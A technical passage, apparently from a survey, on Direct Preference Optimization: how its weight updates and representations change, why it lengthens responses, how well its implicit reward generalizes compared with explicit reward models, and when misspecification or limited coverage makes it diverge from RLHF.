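A random matrix has a stable rank of 0.436 on this scale, so all three updates were far more concentrated than noise. But the update to the model that learned nothing about the preferences had practically the same size and stable rank as the updates to the models that did. The sizes were probably similar because AdamW largely cancels differences in the size of the gradients, and all the runs had the same learning rate and about 570 steps.

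The labels affected the direction of the update. The cosine similarity was 0.084 between the updates from the two ordinary runs, 0.040 between those from the first ordinary run and the control, and 0.001 between those from the second and the control. Some runs had more training pairs in common than others, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the preferences. The experiment also covers only one small model, which learned weakly. Its average training loss in the first run was 0.69, about the same as before training.

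Other comparisons in the paper support the same conclusion about rank. Ordinary language-model training on Wikipedia text with shuffled words gave the most concentrated updates of all. A model's behavior can also change greatly while the effective rank of its weights barely changes. Altaf added a random update to the base model, the same size as Qwen3-0.6B's real one. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to about 5%. This result weakens earlier researchers' inference that post-training is superficial because it barely changes effective rank.

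Rounding can also distort the measurements. Released models usually store weights with limited precision, so small changes may disappear. In the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices were identical before and after training. Only 13% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

The similarity between weights before and after training should be interpreted with the same caution. Lee and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.99 for every set of weights in GPT-2, and suspected that the KL penalty had kept the changes small. But Altaf reports a similarity of 0.995 for the SFT stage of OLMo 2 1B, even though SFT has no KL penalty. That update was 9.8% as large as the weights, so weights can change considerably even when their cosine similarity stays above 0.99.

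Editing a weight update and observing how the model behaves is more informative than summarizing the update's shape. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) edited LoRA updates from preference training. The few strongest directions accounted for most of the visible change in behavior but didn't reproduce the full result alone. The many weak directions had little effect on their own. Repeating the edit on a model trained with swapped labels would show how much of this pattern comes from the preferences.

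### What representation geometry measures

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran 15,000 web texts through checkpoints of Tülu 3.1 8B and recorded the model's internal vector (the hidden embedding) at the end of each text. They then measured how these 15,000 vectors spread out.

The first measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions the vectors effectively use. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along direction $i$, then

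$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal variance give a RankMe of 4. If one direction holds 97% of the variance and the other three hold 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2. The second measure, αReQ, describes how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weaker ones. The tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance when αReQ is 1, and a hundredth when it is 2.

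RankMe rose during SFT and DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that software can check. The variance therefore spread over more directions during DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that DPO resembles contrastive learning, a computer vision method that also separates positive from negative examples and has a similar effect. They describe their findings as primarily correlational, and they have no control with swapped labels for the rise during DPO.

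The rise in RankMe is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of Raina and colleagues' account, in which DPO adds the same vector to every embedding. That would move the whole set without changing its variance, so RankMe would stay the same. But the two studies used different models and texts, and RankMe could change if the shifts were all in one direction but varied in size.

RankMe measures how embeddings differ between texts, while diversity usually means differences among several answers to one prompt, so a higher RankMe also doesn't mean more varied answers. Li and colleagues found a loss of diversity in the reinforcement-learning stage. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer competition math problems after that stage than before it. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. The squeezing effect is a reason to expect less variety after DPO, but testing this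 directly would require sampling several answers per prompt before and after the DPO stage.

### Why responses get longer

Longer responses are the best-documented side effect of DPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO exploited length on two standard human-feedback datasets across a range of settings. The problem was already known from RLHF. It comes partly from the data, since public preference datasets tend to favor longer responses.

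A toy model shows how the loss can exaggerate this tendency. Suppose a single weight sets the logit of the end token at every position, and the model gives that token a probability of $q$ everywhere. For a response of $n$ tokens, including the end token, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to this weight is $1 - nq$. SFT therefore settles at $q = 1/n$, where the model's average length matches that of the examples. In a DPO step of strength $c$, the weight changes by

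$$c\,\big[(1 - n_w q) - (1 - n_l q)\big] = c\,q\,(n_l - n_w)$$

If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, this is negative for every value of $q$. Training keeps making the end token less likely, even after the model's answers have become longer than the chosen ones. The effect weakens as $c$ and $q$ shrink, but it never reverses. In real models, the probability of stopping depends on context, so the effect should be less extreme, but any weight that affects stopping at many positions has a similar imbalance.

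*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also argues that DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length. Its modified loss separates verbosity from the rest of the response when computing the likelihood. With this loss, responses became 10–40% shorter and performance improved.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* instead derives a loss with a penalty for length. If the RLHF objective charges α for every token, the derivation of DPO gives

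$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(n_w - n_l)\big)$$

If α = 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.27 instead of 0.5, because length already explains part of the preference. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. This loss raised length-corrected win rates by up to 15–20%.

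Length normalization divides each log-probability by the number of tokens. SimPO does this, and it also drops the reference model and adds a target margin γ:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{n_l}\,\ell_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\Big)$$

If every token's log-probability rises by 0.05, a 300-token response gains 15 in total and a 200-token response gains 10, but both averages rise by 0.05. With length normalization, a response no longer counts for more just because it has more tokens. But normalization doesn't remove a preference for longer responses in the data. In the toy model, the push on the end token becomes proportional to $1/n_w - 1/n_l$, which is still negative when the chosen response is longer.

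Other surface features can matter too. Ferrao and colleagues used SimPO to train adapters that could only strengthen or weaken recognizable features inside two frozen Gemma 2 models. They then switched off the adapter's changes to one kind of feature at a time. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the changes to style features, such as list formatting and punctuation, but only to 2.63 without the changes to features related to honesty, ethics and safety. The difference was smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the others. The adapters also badly damaged the models, with the larger one's GSM8K score falling from 76% to 0%, so ordinary DPO may depend less on style than these adapters did.

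## How well does the trained model judge responses it has not seen?

The implicit reward can score any response, including ones not in the preference data. Researchers have tested how often the better response in a new pair gets the higher implicit reward, and how often it gets the higher raw probability from the model. The two measures often differ, and neither shows how good the model's own answers are.

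### Implicit reward, probability and generation

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, two good and two bad, and the preference data compare one good response with one bad one. The table gives the probabilities under the reference model and under two models that DPO might produce.

| Response | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (good) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rejected (bad) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
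| Unseen, good | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Unseen, bad | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

In both trained models, the chosen response is 1.5 times as likely as before training, and the rejected response is half as likely. With β = 1, the implicit rewards of the two responses are 0.41 and −0.69, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the rejected response is still more than three times as likely as the chosen one, because it was ten times as likely under the reference model. The margin between the implicit rewards is log 3 ≈ 1.10, and it would have to exceed log 10 ≈ 2.30 for the chosen response to become the more likely one.

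The pair also gives little information about what the models write. The reference model gives a good answer 40% of the time, model A 70%, and model B 23%.

Let $c$ be the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one under the reference model. The implicit reward ranks the two responses correctly if the margin is above 0, but the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability only if the margin is above $c$.

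### Ranking accuracy

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Angelica Chen, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Openly available models trained with DPO or RLHF generally scored below 60% on common preference datasets. The table shows results on AlpacaFarm, where the researchers also estimated the accuracy of a policy that perfectly optimized the DPO or RLHF objective.

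| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ranking accuracy, per-token average | Idealized ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

The first column is below 50% partly because chosen responses are usually longer, and each additional token lowers a response's total probability. Averaging over tokens corrects for this, but a language model doesn't sample responses according to their per-token average, so the corrected figure is harder to interpret.

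The idealized figures come from the formula for the shared optimum of DPO and RLHF, using the fraction of annotators who preferred each response as its preference probability. At β = 0.1, a 75% vote shifts the log-probability gap by 11 in favor of the chosen response, which corrects the order only if $c$ is below 11. The table gives the median over a range of β values. For unanimous votes, the formula gives infinite odds, so Chen, Malladi and colleagues substituted a fraction slightly below 100%.

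These figures depend heavily on how strong the preferences are. The earlier estimate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that the optimal policy would fail to favor the chosen response in 45.5% of pairs, corresponds to an idealized accuracy of 54.5%. The reward scores behind that estimate differed by about 0.02 on average, which in the Bradley–Terry model means that annotators choose the higher-scoring response 50.5% of the time. Nearly unanimous votes imply much larger differences. The gap between 42% and 99% therefore does not reliably measure how far training fell short.

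### Why DPO rarely reverses the order

Chen, Malladi and colleagues ran DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B, and tracked how the rankings of 1,000 training pairs changed during each run. By the time the validation loss reached its minimum, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched to the right one. The loss had fallen mainly because the margin grew on pairs that were already in the right order.

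Their Theorem 4.1 gives the loss at which a pair switches. The chosen response becomes at least as likely as the rejected one exactly when the pair's loss is no higher than

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.313 for $c = 10$, 0.127 for $c = 20$, and 0.009 for $c = 47$. A $c$ of 47 is about one standard deviation of the gaps in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every pair starts with the same loss and weight, whatever its $c$, so DPO gives no extra weight to pairs that start far out of order. By the time a pair with $c = 47$ switches, its weight has shrunk to 0.009. Pairs that were hard to switch also tended to have much longer responses, as expected, because differences in log-probability add up over tokens.

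Ranking two responses in the wrong order is not necessarily a fault, because a response's probability depends on its length and exact wording as well as its quality. The models trained with RLHF also had the same low accuracy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. In their experiments, it rose with the win rate early in training but kept rising later as the win rate fell.

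In their work on the equivalence of DPO and RLHF, Yang and colleagues ran SFT on rejected responses from 20–40% of the data, after which the reference model favored the rejected response in 53–60% of pairs. During DPO, many of these pairs gained a positive margin, but the model still favored the rejected response. A modified loss with a larger target margin got the model to favor the chosen response in most of them, and it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15–17% to 24–28%.

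The better order may not have caused this gain. In a separate test with the ordinary reference model, Yang and colleagues tried a simpler loss that treats the reference model as neutral whenever it favors the rejected response. This loss also favors the correct order directly, but its win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for the larger target margin.

### Implicit rewards against explicit reward models

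The implicit reward is a much better judge than the raw probability. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared it with explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They built both kinds of model from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, training each model on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets, including summaries and answers to web-research questions. The table shows the percentage of pairs ordered correctly, averaged over the three base models.

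| Training data | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |

On new pairs from the training dataset, the DPO-trained model and the explicit reward model were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Lin and colleagues report an average difference of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7.

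DPO's implicit reward did worse than an explicit reward model in two controlled tests, one with new responses and one with new prompts. In the first, Llama 3 models wrote new responses to UltraFeedback prompts. In the second, models trained on Reddit summaries judged summaries of news articles.

Gemma-2B's implicit reward was an exception when trained on Chatbot Arena. It scored about one point higher than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on another chat dataset. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, it averaged 60.1% against the explicit model's 56.3%, with most of the lead coming from the reasoning pairs. With the other two training sets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

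A few percentage points of accuracy can matter when a developer uses the scores to label new data. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on the model's own responses to new prompts. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

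A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), found a larger difference. The implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ordered 55.4% of pairs correctly, while several explicit reward models of similar size scored between 62% and 70%. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the implicit reward.

### Does a good judge need to be a good generator?

One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them, since raising a response's implicit reward also means making the model more likely to write it. An explicit reward model only has to recognize them. For many tasks, finding a correct answer is much harder than checking one, so the need to do both might make the implicit reward less accurate.

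Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this argument fails. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model can judge answers perfectly and still produce a correct one only about once in 45,000 attempts.

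They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large graph. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that didn't. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs and tested it on 200 new ones.

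The implicit reward ordered 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%. But when the researchers sampled one response for each training and test graph, the model produced no correct cycles.

Training may have improved generation even though none of the 1,200 samples succeeded. A random ordering of ten vertices traces a given cycle about once in 181,000 attempts, so even a hundredfold improvement would probably yield no successes in that many samples. The model learned to judge cycles without being able to produce them reliably, so implicit rewards can be accurate even where generation is hard. The experiment doesn't show whether the difficulty of generation explains differences between the answers of models trained with DPO and with RLHF.

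### How the implicit reward comes to depend on particular tokens

Razin and colleagues propose a different cause. The two kinds of reward model can use the same network, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. An explicit model takes the dot product of a trained vector with $h$, the hidden embedding at the end of the response. An implicit model adds up the log-ratios of the response's tokens.

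To see why this matters, hold the hidden embeddings fixed and take a small gradient step on one training pair. For another response, whose final embedding is $\bar h$, the explicit score changes in proportion to

$$\bar h \cdot (h_w - h_l)$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the final embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. The score rises if $\bar h$ aligns better with the chosen response's embedding than with the rejected one's. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains too, even if it has no words in common with the original.

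The implicit reward changes in proportion to a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\sum_{k,j} \rho^w_{k,j}\; \bar h_k \cdot h^w_j \;-\; \sum_{k,j} \rho^l_{k,j}\; \bar h_k \cdot h^l_j$$

The embeddings $h^w_j$ and $h^l_j$ are the same as in the analysis of likelihood displacement, and $\bar h_k$ is the corresponding embedding for token $k$ of the other response. Each coefficient ρ is again the dot product of the model's prediction errors at two positions. The coefficient is positive if the two tokens are the same. It is often negative if they are different words that would fit equally well in the same place, and similar embeddings then *lower* the paraphrase's score.

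Suppose the chosen response is "The answer is yes", and after "The answer is" the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and "no" 0.2. An upward push on "yes" lowers the logit of "certainly" more than that of "no", because "certainly" was more likely. In another context with the same probabilities and a similar embedding, the coefficient for the change in log-probability is −0.42 for "certainly" and −0.32 for "no", so the word that agrees with the chosen response loses more than the word that contradicts it. A downward push on a rejected response raises the most likely substitutes for its tokens the most.

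Razin and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which every response is a single token and the embeddings stay fixed. They prove that the implicit reward gives equal scores to any two tokens that never appeared as responses in training, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%, however informative the embeddings are. An explicit reward model can order these tokens correctly if the embeddings separate good responses from bad ones.

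### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The experiments trained all the weights, including those that produce the embeddings. In the simplest experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Both kinds of reward model learned to perfectly order four chosen responses, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones, such as "My judgement: no". Razin and colleagues then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ordered every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right. They had learned the reverse preference for the new wordings, which the example with "certainly" suggests can happen.

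Eight handwritten responses and 50 passes through the data make this an extreme case. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test responses. The math and code pairs came from the RewardBench and RewardMATH benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage of pairs that each kind of model ordered correctly.

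| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench math | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model on every version of UltraFeedback, though it stayed above chance on the paraphrases. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that paraphrases of chosen responses lost probability more slowly during DPO than paraphrases of rejected ones. The implicit reward evidently learns something from ordinary preference data that carries over to new wordings, but less than an explicit model does.

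A third kind of reward model supports the explanation. It prompts the language model to judge whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Because the score is always the probability of the same token, it doesn't directly depend on the probability of the response's own words. This reward model reached 71.4% on the held-out pairs and 66.7% on the paraphrases, much closer to the explicit model than to the implicit one. The gap between the explicit and implicit models remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they had the explicit model average the embeddings of all the response's tokens.

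On math and code, the implicit reward did at least as well as the explicit model. It still led on code, 74.0% to 60.4%, when the researchers trained on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs instead. But after this math training, it scored only 51.5% on RewardBench math, compared with 98.8% for the explicit model and 73.7% for the implicit reward after training on general chat. The implicit reward therefore seems to have learned features of the RewardMATH solutions that didn't carry over to differently written ones.

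Reliance on tokens explains why the explicit model loses its advantage when the subject changes, since its embeddings may not separate good from bad responses in the new subject. It doesn't explain why the implicit reward is 22 points better on math after chat training, and Razin and colleagues leave this question open.

Razin and colleagues' results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues on new pairs from the training dataset. They found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback, where Lin and colleagues found less than 2. The amount of data may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues made five passes over 2,000 pairs, until both kinds of model ordered more than 99% of them correctly, whereas Lin and colleagues made one or two passes over a much larger dataset.

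With so few pairs, an implicit reward may rely more on memorizing them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) tested this by training on randomized labels, which leave no real preference to learn. The implicit reward fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and its validation loss rose, while the explicit model's loss stayed near that of random guessing. The paper attributes the difference to capacity, because an explicit model computes its score with one trained vector, while an implicit model has a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' account, since those extra vectors allow the implicit reward to treat two words with the same meaning differently.

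## When does DPO miss the solution that reward learning would reach?

In DPO, the implicit reward also determines how often the model writes each response, so any error in the reward is also an error in the policy. Even with perfect optimization, DPO and two-stage RLHF can produce different policies if the model can't express the true reward or if the preference data leave out some responses. Both methods can go wrong in the same way when annotators disagree systematically.

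### A policy that can't express the reward

Gopalan and colleagues describe the minimum of the DPO loss as a projection. Given unlimited comparisons from annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO considers every reward that the policy can express and picks the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \hat p_{ij}\big)$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times annotators compared responses $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the true probability that they prefer $i$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the probability given by the implicit reward. If the policy cannot express a reward that makes the sum zero, DPO reduces errors on commonly compared pairs by allowing errors on rarely compared ones.

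The example has one prompt and three responses, called Good, Best and Poor here, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy has a single weight θ and gives Good, Best and Poor logits of θ, −θ and 0.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between Good and Poor. Annotators choose Good 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting θ to 1/β. But this weight raises Good and also lowers Best. The table shows the result for β = 1, along with the one-weight model's best policy under the RLHF objective.

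| Response | Reward | Reference | DPO | Best available policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.091 |
| Best | 3 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.664 |
| Poor | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Expected reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO has reversed the order of Good and Best, and the expected reward is lower than before training. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, and the labels contain no mistakes beyond the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The outcome depends on how often each pair is compared. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO puts Best first as long as Good-Poor comparisons make up less than about 65% of the data.

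Two-stage RLHF would find the policy in the last column if its reward model can represent all three rewards. The example proves this failure is possible, but its policy has one weight and a language model has billions, so it doesn't show how large the failure is in practice.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number δ. The loss for a pair becomes

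$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

The extra numbers, δ, let the loss fit preferences that the policy can't express. Without a restriction, they could fit all the preferences and leave the policy with nothing to learn. A penalty therefore keeps δ times the gradient of the response's log-probability at the reference model close to zero on average. For small changes to the policy, adding such a δ to the true reward doesn't change the RLHF solution.

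In the example, the gradient is 1 for Good, −1 for Best and 0 for Poor, so δ must be the same for Good and Best. For Good, Best and Poor respectively, implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 plus δ values of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 give the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Because the fit is perfect, the comparison counts no longer affect the solution, which is θ = −1/(2β) and favors Best.

The proof that AuxDPO finds the RLHF solution assumes that β is large, so that the optimal policy stays near the reference model. With β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 in the example, and the exact optimum is −0.053. With β = 1, the values are −0.5 and −0.995, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only about half as far as it should. The approximation requires reward differences to be small compared with β, which is often not true at a typical β of 0.1. DPO fails in the example whether or not β is large, because its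 solution is always θ = 1/β.

Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. They trained it either on UltraFeedback or on 80% of the benchmark's questions, with correct answers as the chosen responses, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
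|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO's lead over DPO is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. However, the lead doesn't show that misspecification caused DPO's weaker results, because the extra number AuxDPO adds for each response can also absorb noisy labels that the policy would otherwise have to fit.

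### When the reward model is the weak part

RLHF's advantage in the example disappears if its reward model is as limited as the policy. A reward model with one weight, added for Good and subtracted for Best, would learn the same wrong reward from the same comparisons.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out the general pattern for unlimited data and perfect optimization:

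| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

Reward models can be much smaller than the policies they train. Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2022 work on RLHF used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. When only the policy is limited, online DPO can't close the gap between standard DPO and reward learning, but it can outperform both when the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way.

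With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even if both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while an explicit reward model can achieve roughly $k \log d / n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the explicit model needs about 1% as many comparisons, ignoring constants. But it achieves this rate only if its training limits how many features it can use. Ordinary reward-model training has no such limit, so RLHF may not usually gain this much from its separate reward stage.

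### Responses that no one compared

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, comparing only A and B left C's probability unconstrained. The consequences are worse if C, instead of being the best answer, is gibberish with a reward of −5. The table keeps everything else the same.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | 0.380 | 0.619 | 0.001 | 0.582 | 0.28 |
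| Mostly gibberish | 0.0038 | 0.0062 | 0.990 | 0.582 | −6.48 |

The second policy divides the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so the margin between them doesn't change. The DPO loss therefore stays the same, even if the model writes gibberish 99% of the time.

An explicit reward model trained on these comparisons has no data on C either. If it scored C about 5.5 points above B, RLHF would reach the same policy. DPO and RLHF differ in how they treat responses outside the data.

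Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO is riskier than PPO. They prove that every policy PPO can reach with a learned reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot reach. In their counterexample, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain only a preference for the first over the second. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimizes the DPO loss, even though the reference never produces the third response. PPO's optimum is (1, 0, 0), with zero probability on the third response because the KL penalty rules out any response with a reference probability of zero.

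The counterexample depends on that zero, and a language model's softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If the reference gives every response some probability, then any policy is the RLHF optimum for some reward, by Theorem 1 of the original DPO paper. A policy that minimizes the DPO loss then corresponds to a reward that fits the comparisons equally well, and an unrestricted reward model could learn that reward. The counterexample also doesn't show that training would reach the bad policy. With one pair and a separate logit for each response, every DPO step makes the chosen response more likely, as shown earlier.

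Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was not in the data. The explicit reward model also scored some responses outside the data too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept them unlikely.

### How much coverage DPO needs

Song and colleagues prove how much coverage each method needs, for data that the reference model wrote. Global coverage means that no policy can give a response more than $C$ times its reference probability. A policy could put all its probability on one response, so the reference must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. If the implicit reward also has a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference model's responses, DPO falls short of the best RLHF objective by at most an amount proportional to

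$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

This guarantee is far too loose to be useful for language models. A 200-token response in which each token has probability 0.8 already requires a $C$ of at least $2 \times 10^{19}$.

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee at all. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference model never writes the third, β is 0.1, and the implicit rewards of the first two are each 0.01 too low. The first two each have $e^{-0.1} \approx 90.5\%$ of their optimal probability, and the other 9.5% goes to the third. The third has zero probability under the reference model, so the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity. In a real language model the divergence would be finite, and Gopalan and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether DPO would ever produce such a policy.

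Gopalan and colleagues also object that global coverage isn't sufficient, because DPO failed in their example even though every response had a reference probability of 1/3. Their example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the implicit reward is already nearly correct, which their one-weight policy couldn't satisfy.

RLHF needs less coverage if its reward model gives bounded scores. Suppose all scores lie between −$R$ and $R$. Moving away from the reference model can then raise the expected score by at most $2R$, so the optimal policy's KL divergence from that model is at most $2R/\beta$. The data only need to cover policies within that limit. Song and colleagues call this local coverage and note that developers commonly clip or normalize reward scores, which keeps them bounded. DPO's implicit reward has no such natural limit.

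RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but it can still be weak. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, for example, the KL limit is 20, and a response could become up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely.

*Pessimistic* methods relax the coverage requirement by giving less weight to high rewards where there is little data. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) proves an error bound for a pessimistic version of DPO. The bound requires the data to cover only the responses of the optimal policy and a baseline policy. The paper uses the source of the chosen responses as the baseline.

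We can learn little from these results about how a network generalizes to responses outside the data. Suppose a single weight $w$ adds 0, $w$ and $2w$ to the logits of A, B and C. Comparisons between only A and B then fix $w$ at 1, and the policy gives C a probability of 0.529. That probability is exactly right if C's reward is 2, as in the original example, but far too high if C is gibberish.

Song and colleagues found helpful generalization in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. The data covered only 50 of the responses, but DPO raised the probability of the best one, which was outside the data, while the chosen responses became less likely. In a second simulation, where the responses shared no features, DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, but the data gave no information about which of them were good.

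### A KL penalty on fresh samples

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective applies to whatever the current policy writes. DPO derives its loss from the same penalty, but then evaluates the loss only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues therefore propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds an explicit penalty:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

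HyPO estimates the second term from responses that the current model generates during training. These responses need no labels or reward scores, only their probabilities under the two models.

In the gibberish example, all policies with the right ratio of A to B have the same DPO loss. With a very small λ, the penalty selects the one closest to the reference model, which is about (0.30, 0.48, 0.22). This prevents the gibberish response, C, from getting most of the probability. But the penalty contains no information about whether C is bad, so C stays near its reference probability of 0.2.

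Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows averages over three training seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

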